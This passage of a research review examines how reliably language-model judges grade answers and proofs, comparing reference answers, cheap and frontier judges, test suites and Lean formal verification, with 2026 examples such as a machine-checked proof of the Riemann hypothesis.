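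A judge's own answer can help as a reference when the judge can answer the question but may hurt when it can't. When GPT-4o chose between two answers, using its own answer as a reference raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on the questions it could answer. On those it couldn't, kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16, though the margins of error are wide enough that this fall could be noise.

Good references can also make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B with human references reached a kappa of 0.63 over all questions, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own references and 0.47 with none. When both had human references, GPT-4o was ahead by only 0.05. In pairwise judging, Qwen reached an F1 score of 0.85, nearly matching the 0.86 GPT-4o reached with its own references.

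*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already reported that models which answered a question wrongly could still judge answers to it accurately once they had the reference. Neither study provides much evidence about hard mathematics. Krumdick and colleagues used mostly finance questions, and although many need a calculation, none is close to an Olympiad problem.

### Which mistakes the reference removes

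Judges without a reference are often too generous. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found this in three languages. Adding the reference changed up to 85% of the verdicts, though that was the most extreme result. The changes mostly agreed with a sample of human labels. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes a similar tendency in 12 judges that gave scores instead of verdicts. The scores bunched near the top of the scale, because most answers look strong when there is nothing to compare them with.

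But stronger judges aren't always too generous. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested a recent frontier model, Claude Opus 5.5, and two small models as judges. They used 755 questions about a type of solar cell, such as the median efficiency of cells made in a certain way, and calculated the reference answers from a database of 45,441 devices. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B answered each question in six set-ups, which differed in what it could look up, and got 20.4% of its 4,530 answers right.

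| Judge | Reference | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 97.7% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 69.3% | 88.9% | 79% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 83.4% | 89.7% | 87% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 58.9% | 54.3% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 92.7% | 83.0% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 77.6% | 42.0% | 60% |

Without the reference answer, Claude rejected nearly a third of the correct answers and accepted about a ninth of the wrong ones. The small judges accepted around half of the wrong ones. Qwen3-14B was grading its own answers, which may have made it more lenient.

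The small judges still made many mistakes when they were given the reference answer. They had to find the claim in a few sentences of prose and apply a tolerance, such as counting a median within 5% as right. So comparing an answer with a reference also takes some ability, though much less than solving the problem.

These mistakes also changed the ranking of the six set-ups. Claude ranked them all correctly when it had the reference, but both small judges put the worst one first when they didn't. In that set-up the solver couldn't look anything up and was right 4.2% of the time, but Qwen3-14B accepted 68% of its wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91%. Without the reference, Claude had most trouble with the best set-up, where the solver could query the database. It accepted 47% of the wrong answers from that set-up, compared with 6% to 11% from the set-ups that only searched text, so it scored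 the best set-up at 66.4% instead of the true 52.6%. With the reference, it accepted 0.8% of the wrong answers from the best set-up.

Han and colleagues also gave the judge the passages the solver had retrieved, along with any database queries and their results. Claude's balanced accuracy stayed at 79%. Eight passages aren't enough to check a median taken over hundreds of papers. Background material does help when it contains the answer. In one test from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge had a balanced accuracy of 64.5% with no help, 85.2% with the relevant knowledge, and 91.9% with a reference answer instead. The last figure is slightly inflated, since the correct answers in that test repeated the reference.

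The solar cell questions are an extreme case because no judge could have worked out most of the answers without the database. A good judge can solve many mathematics problems unaided, so a reference should help less in mathematics, except on problems the judge can't solve.

### Reference proofs and cheap judges

The most useful evidence on proofs comes from Grayzel, who gave every judge a reference solution and asked whether cheap open models could replace frontier ones. Ma and colleagues (2026) had already built a judge called ProofGrader. According to Grayzel, it reaches expert-level agreement by combining a strong reasoning model with reference solutions and marking schemes. Grayzel left out the marking schemes and varied the model.

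The table adds cheaper judges to the results given earlier for 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, where the pass mark was 6 out of 7. The counts again follow from the published scores:

| Judge | Agreement with human decision | Passing proofs accepted | Failing proofs rejected | Cost of grading all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 52 of 57 | 123 of 143 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 45 of 57 | 127 of 143 | $0.70 |
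| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 53 of 57 | 118 of 143 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default reasoning | 84.0% | 54 of 57 | 114 of 143 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 52 of 57 | 107 of 143 | $0.71 |
| A judge that fails everything | 71.5% | 0 of 57 | 143 of 143 | $0 |

GPT-OSS-120B did as well as Claude at about a hundredth of the price. It scored 87.5% in the best of four runs and averaged 85.1%. DeepSeek averaged 88.1%. The leading judges' scores are too close to rank them on 200 proofs, but the cheap judges are clearly not far behind. The frontier models' marks followed the human marks slightly more closely on this sample, so those models may still be better at telling a fair attempt from a poor one.

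A judge still needs to reason when it has the solution. In an exploratory sample, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human decisions 72% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 84% at its highest.

Naik and colleagues found that small judges without references were up to 11 points behind frontier ones in balanced accuracy. Grayzel suggests that a judge given a reference has less work to do. That could plausibly close the gap, but the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it. Naik and colleagues counted only a perfect 7 as correct, used different prompts and mostly different models, and reported balanced accuracy, whereas Grayzel reports agreement. Neither study ran the same judge on the same proofs both with and without the reference.

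GPT-OSS-120B is the only small judge that appears in both. Without a reference, it reached 86% balanced accuracy on IMO-GradingBench using the 12-call ensemble. With a reference, it scored about 85% on the full collection of 1,000 proofs using one call. If the different pass marks don't distort this comparison too much, a reference helps this judge about as much as 11 extra calls with carefully chosen prompts.

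### Two votes or three

Grayzel also combined the three cheap judges. Under the majority rule a proof passes if two of them accept it, and under the unanimous rule all three have to. The table counts the mistakes of each rule on IMO-GradingBench and on ProofBench, a set of 435 contest proofs that Ma and colleagues released with expert marks:

| Collection | Rule | Passing proofs wrongly failed | Failing proofs wrongly passed |
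|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-GradingBench | Majority | 30 of 341 | 107 of 659 |
| IMO-GradingBench | Unanimous | 76 of 341 | 45 of 659 |
| ProofBench | Majority | 17 of 94 | 21 of 341 |
| ProofBench | Unanimous | 39 of 94 | 7 of 341 |

Requiring all three votes cut false acceptances by more than half in both collections but more than doubled false rejections. This suits someone filtering proofs for publication better than someone measuring how good a solver is.

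Neither rule was more accurate overall. Grayzel had predicted in writing that the unanimous rule would be more accurate on 600 proofs set aside to test it, but it tied with the majority rule at 87.3%. Gemma was the worst of the three judges on IMO-GradingBench and the best on ProofBench, so a developer can't safely choose a judge by its results on one collection and rely on it for another.

Many of the remaining mistakes involve borderline proofs. Of the 45 failing proofs that all three judges passed, 32 had a human mark of 4 or 5. The judges couldn't award either mark, so they had to round these proofs up to a pass or down to almost nothing. Grayzel then had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier marks, and it agreed with the humans on 22 and with the judges on 18. Its decisions often depended on a single technical point that a reference solution doesn't settle, such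 as whether a solver may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

### When the reference is wrong

A judge that trusts a wrong reference fails correct answers and passes any that contain the same mistake. Krumdick and colleagues checked GPT-4's references for the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were faulty. Some gave the wrong answer, and others reached the right one by invalid reasoning.

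To measure the damage, the team edited good references so that they led to a wrong answer, and compared them with other kinds. These are averages over the five judges, on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly:

| Reference | Kappa with human markers |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by a person | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
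| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

Giving the judges a slightly wrong reference answer was much worse than giving them none, but a reference for a completely different question did no harm, presumably because it was obviously irrelevant.

A judge that strictly followed the wrong references would have rejected nearly every correct answer, and its kappa would have been around zero. The actual kappa is higher mostly because the judges mistakenly claimed that answers agreed with the reference when they didn't. Occasionally a judge detected that the reference was wrong and overruled it. This helps when the judge is right, but a judge willing to overrule references can also reject a correct one.

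Even a few wrong references can affect rankings at the top of a leaderboard. If 5% of them are wrong and the judge always follows them, a perfect solver scores 95%. A solver that shares some of those mistakes could score higher, as the copy of the judge did in the earlier yes-or-no example. When one model writes the references, models closely related to it are the most likely to benefit.

### Other routes, and wrong routes

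A reference is most useful when it gives the only acceptable answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* concludes that a reference does harm when it is one of many acceptable answers. In a test on summaries, a reference seemed to make the judge object to correct sentences, although the effect was significant under only one of two scoring methods.

Many mathematics problems have a single right answer, but some have several. One MT-Bench question asks for an *x* that makes 4x³ − 9x − 14 equal to zero. The only real solution is 2, but there are also two complex ones, −1 ± (√3/2)*i*. A solver that lists all three is right, but a judge whose reference gives only "*x* = 2" needs enough algebra to recognize that. The problem is more serious for proofs. Even with reference solutions, the automatic grader that Luong and colleagues built sometimes marked down correct but unconventional proofs. Strong solvers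 are more likely to write such proofs, so a reference may help least with the solutions that are hardest to judge.

Programs vary even more than proofs, since two correct programs for the same problem may share hardly any lines. The results above come from mathematics, science and finance, so they don't show how much a reference program would help a judge grade code.

A short reference answer also can't expose bad reasoning. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A judge that only compares answers will pass this, along with the many ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. A full worked solution gives the judge a better chance of noticing such errors, but the judge still has to check the steps.

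### Problems without a reference

Good references take a long time to produce. Krumdick and colleagues and their experts spent about an hour writing and checking each finance question, and Olympiad problems would take longer. Their results suggest that letting a model write the reference and having a person verify it would save time. Verified GPT-4o references did nearly as well as human ones, and the margins of error overlap. However, the judges were already more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, and using their own answers as references widened that gap.

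This saves work only when a person can tell whether the model's solution is right. For a research problem that nobody has solved, the only possible reference is the model's own proof, and checking that proof is what the judge was supposed to do.

Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample of questions that have references before relying on it for questions that don't. This is sensible, but the sample can contain only problems somebody has already solved. If those are easier than the rest, the judge will look more reliable than it is.

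## When can tests and formal proofs replace the judge?

Running a program or checking a formal proof can replace an LLM judge when someone can state exactly what counts as correct. The result then doesn't depend on the judge's ability or on how convincing the answer is. But someone still has to judge whether the tests or the formal statement match what the problem asked.

### What a run settles

Running the prime-counting program once shows that it prints 0 instead of 62, whatever comments someone adds to the code. One run is enough because the program takes no input. Most programs take input, and a test only shows what happens on the input it uses.

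Suppose that a bug affects 1% of inputs and that a tester picks inputs at random. Each test misses the bug with probability 0.99, so the chance that 100 tests all miss it is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

It takes about 300 tests to reduce this to 5%. For a bug that affects one input in 10,000, it takes about 30,000.

Well-chosen inputs can be far more effective than random ones. A hundred random tests will almost certainly miss a bug that appears only when two numbers between 1 and 1,000,000 are equal, but a single test with equal numbers exposes it. However, the tester has to think of that case, just as a judge does when reading the code.

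A test also needs the right output, and finding it can amount to solving the problem. Some judges in CodeJudgeBench did barely better than guessing when they had to pick the test with the right output. Some tasks avoid this difficulty. A test of a sorting program only has to confirm that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. For other tasks, a slow but simple program can supply the right outputs for small inputs.

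### Faulty test suites

Published test suites can reject correct programs and accept wrong ones. Crupi and colleagues took their programming problems from CoderEval, a benchmark of 460 problems that each come with a reference program and tests, and checked the tests before relying on them. The reference program failed the tests in 59 problems. An empty function passed in nine Java problems, and a function that only returned a default value, such as zero, passed in 18 more problems. The team dropped all 86 problems, nearly one in five.

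These checks find only the worst suites. Tests that reject an empty function may still pass a program with a subtle bug, so some of the 374 remaining suites are probably too weak. Farrag found that weak tests can also make an LLM judge look too strict, because faulty programs that pass them are labelled correct and the judge is marked wrong for rejecting them.

### Giving the judge a computer

A judge that can run code still has to decide what to run. The calculation judge in IneqMath was often wrong even though a computer did its arithmetic. When a judge writes its own tests, running them avoids mistakes in tracing the code, but the judge can still get the expected outputs wrong.

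*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) compared a language model working alone with one that had a checking tool. The model with the tool split each mathematics problem into parts, solved them, and passed the results to a checker built on SymPy, a program for exact algebra. The checker gave the right verdict on all 42 of its own test cases, but the full system got only 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems right in three runs, while the model alone got all 20 right every time.

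The checker worked, but the model sometimes gave it the wrong subproblem or changed the answer after the check. The experiment is small, and the model already had a perfect score, so the tool could not improve it. But the experiment shows that a sound tool can make results worse if a model controls the tool's input.

Checking an answer by substitution can miss other solutions. In one of Yin's examples, the right answers were 0 and 2, and the system gave only 2. Substituting 2 confirmed that it worked but couldn't reveal the missing 0. The same thing happens with *x*² = 2*x*, which also has solutions 0 and 2. To find the omission, the checker has to solve the equation independently and compare the full set of solutions.

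### How a formal proof works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. Here is a short theorem with its proof:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The part from `theorem` to `:=` is the statement that if *a* and *b* are even natural numbers, then so is *a* + *b*. The rest is the proof. Since *a* is even, there is a number *m* with *a* = *m* + *m*, and likewise an *n* for *b*. The last line gives *m* + *n* as half of *a* + *b*, and `omega`, an automatic procedure for arithmetic, proves that *a* + *b* = (*m* + *n*) + (*m* + *n*).

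A person or a model writes the statement, and a model can then attempt the proof any number of times. Lean expands each attempt into elementary inferences, and a small program called the kernel checks every one against fixed rules. This check doesn't require understanding why *m* + *n* is the right choice. An attempt that used *m* × *n* instead would fail, however well the model argued for it. A bug in `omega` couldn't get a false step through either, because the kernel also checks its output.

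Checking a proof in Lean removes the main weakness of LLM judges, which is that they accept convincing mistakes. But a model's failure to formalize its solution in Lean is much weaker evidence about whether the solution is correct, because the written argument may still be sound. A grader that requires a formal proof will therefore reject some correct solutions.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could have read that in a day, but by the next day Lean's users had certified it as correct. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities describe four checks:

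- **The statement is right.** Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel accepted it, as did several independent checkers written in different programming languages.

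The independent checkers matter because the kernel is a program and can have bugs. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Lean blog post, the kernel has already had a bug that affected its guarantee against accepting false proofs. Two of the other checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The checks also used a plain export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

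Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check rules out cheating by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, which comes from the same developer as the model that helped find the proof. The shared developer would be a serious worry if an LLM were judging the proof, but anyone can repeat these checks.

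### Does the formal statement match the problem?

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement is short and was already in Mathlib. Other statements are easier to get wrong. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

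That statement compiles, but nobody can prove it. Many mistakes would make a statement false, so a successful proof is some evidence that the statement is right. The more dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove. A version of Fermat's theorem restricted to exponents divisible by four would be true, but it follows from a case that Fermat himself proved. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) observes that methods which catch false statements can't distinguish a true but wrong statement from the intended one.

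The statement of a classification theorem can itself be hard to check. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The list includes 26 exceptional cases, the sporadic groups, and the Lean statement must define each one. According to a Xena post, the theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a mistaken definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false, but a definition that let in too much could still go undetected.

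### Sign errors and old errors

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the release includes Lean versions of many of the proofs. Xena reports that about 45% of the papers have some Lean code, while Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* says about a third of the results had formal proofs. The figures may differ because some of the code is incomplete. Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

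The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, and OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Three withdrawals in a day are weak evidence about the error rate in the rest, but a sign error is easy for a reader to miss, and Lean's kernel would reject a proof that contained one.

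Human experts can miss errors in a proof for decades. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents that turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues used a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. None of the problems overturned the classification, but a judge that treated the published papers as error-free references would have accepted their mistakes as correct.

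### Translating written proofs into Lean

Models improved quickly at this translation, called autoformalization, during 2026. According to Quanta Magazine, Meta claimed in a May paper to have formalized 26 textbooks, but the paper was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can use to verify their own results.

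Compiling code is a poor measure of whether the translation is right. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested eight systems on 227 university-level statements. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two LLM judges from different model families both accepted it. The best-documented case is an agent that could use tools, including feedback from Lean:

| Result for the agent | Statements |
|---|---|
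| Compiled | 198 of 227 (87.2%) |
| Compiled and accepted as faithful | 131 of 227 (57.7%) |

Lean's feedback produced most of the increase in how many of the agent's statements compiled, but nearly half of that increase consisted of statements that failed the test of whether they preserved the problem's meaning. An agent that keeps rewriting a statement until it compiles can end up stating a different problem.

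An LLM judge is still used here, but it grades the statement instead of the proof. This is usually a much smaller task, and in a random sample the combined criterion agreed with the human majority 91.5% of the time. But it rejected some faithful translations. For two of the models, a review found that only 4 of 54 rejections were real translation errors, and most of the others were the judges' mistakes. *SemantEq* (2026) notes that some systems also use LLM judgments of faithfulness for training or to filter translations, where such mistakes could affect later models.

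A valid Lean proof of a faithfully translated statement doesn't show that the written proof is right. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. The claim is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, and the written proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this gives −1 instead of 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to put the faulty argument into Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation. The claim is true, but anyone who took the Lean result as a grade for the written proof would have accepted a faulty proof. Small LLM judges fail in the same way when they silently repair a proof while grading it.

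The same gap appears in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code establishes the theorem but not every argument in the paper, so the paper still needs ordinary review. They don't claim that the paper is wrong.

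They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of written mathematics is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem). No program can solve even the halting problem in every case. This is a worst-case result, so a model may still translate a particular clear text correctly.

Experts in Lean disagree with enthusiasts about how fast to formalize mathematics. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort but warn that a poor one would probably do lasting damage. Checking a formal proof can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine Anthropic's 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own machine ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

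### Grading verifiers by where their certainty comes from

Yin proposes a scale that classifies a check by who supplies its standard of correctness and what a pass guarantees:

| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own word | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem or code | The answer fits the rules |
| L2 | Independent facts, such as a known answer or the result of a run | The answers given are right |
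| L3 | A formal system that can decide one property | Nothing is missing, for that property |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | Nothing is missing, within that domain |
| L5 | A universal verifier | Impossible |

An LLM judge without a reference answer is at L0, even if it and the solver come from different developers, because the two may share mistakes. A reference answer written by another model is also at L0, while one known to be right is at L2. Lean's kernel is at L4, but if a model wrote the formal statement, the statement is at L0. A system can therefore be at L4 for whether the theorem is true and at L0 for whether it answers the question. Checks on open-world questions, such as a medical diagnosis, can't go above L2.

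The scale helps find the weakest part of a check, but it doesn't measure accuracy, as Yin acknowledges. A thorough test suite and a thin one can sit at the same level, and a strong LLM judge at L0 could be right more often than the thin suite. The scale is also a new proposal by one author, and people may apply it differently. When language models classified verification schemes using Yin's rules, they agreed with Yin only moderately (kappa between 0.43 and 0.55).

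### Tasks without such a check

Tests can show that two programs give the same outputs, but not which of them another programmer could maintain. A request to make an app "feel faster" can't be tested until someone decides what it means. The developer has to use judgment to choose a limit, such as pages loading within one second, and a computer can then check whether the app meets it.

Even people find explanations hard to grade. Crupi and colleagues considered using 226 developers' existing ratings of code summaries, but agreement on content was only about 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. They instead had nine people rate 1,163 summaries using clear guidelines, with three ratings per summary. Agreement on content was much higher, but agreement on conciseness and readability was only between 0.56 and 0.62.

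Formal proofs have the same limit, because no kernel can grade explanations. The Lean and Mathlib communities are certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they still look forward to work explaining the new ideas in its proof.
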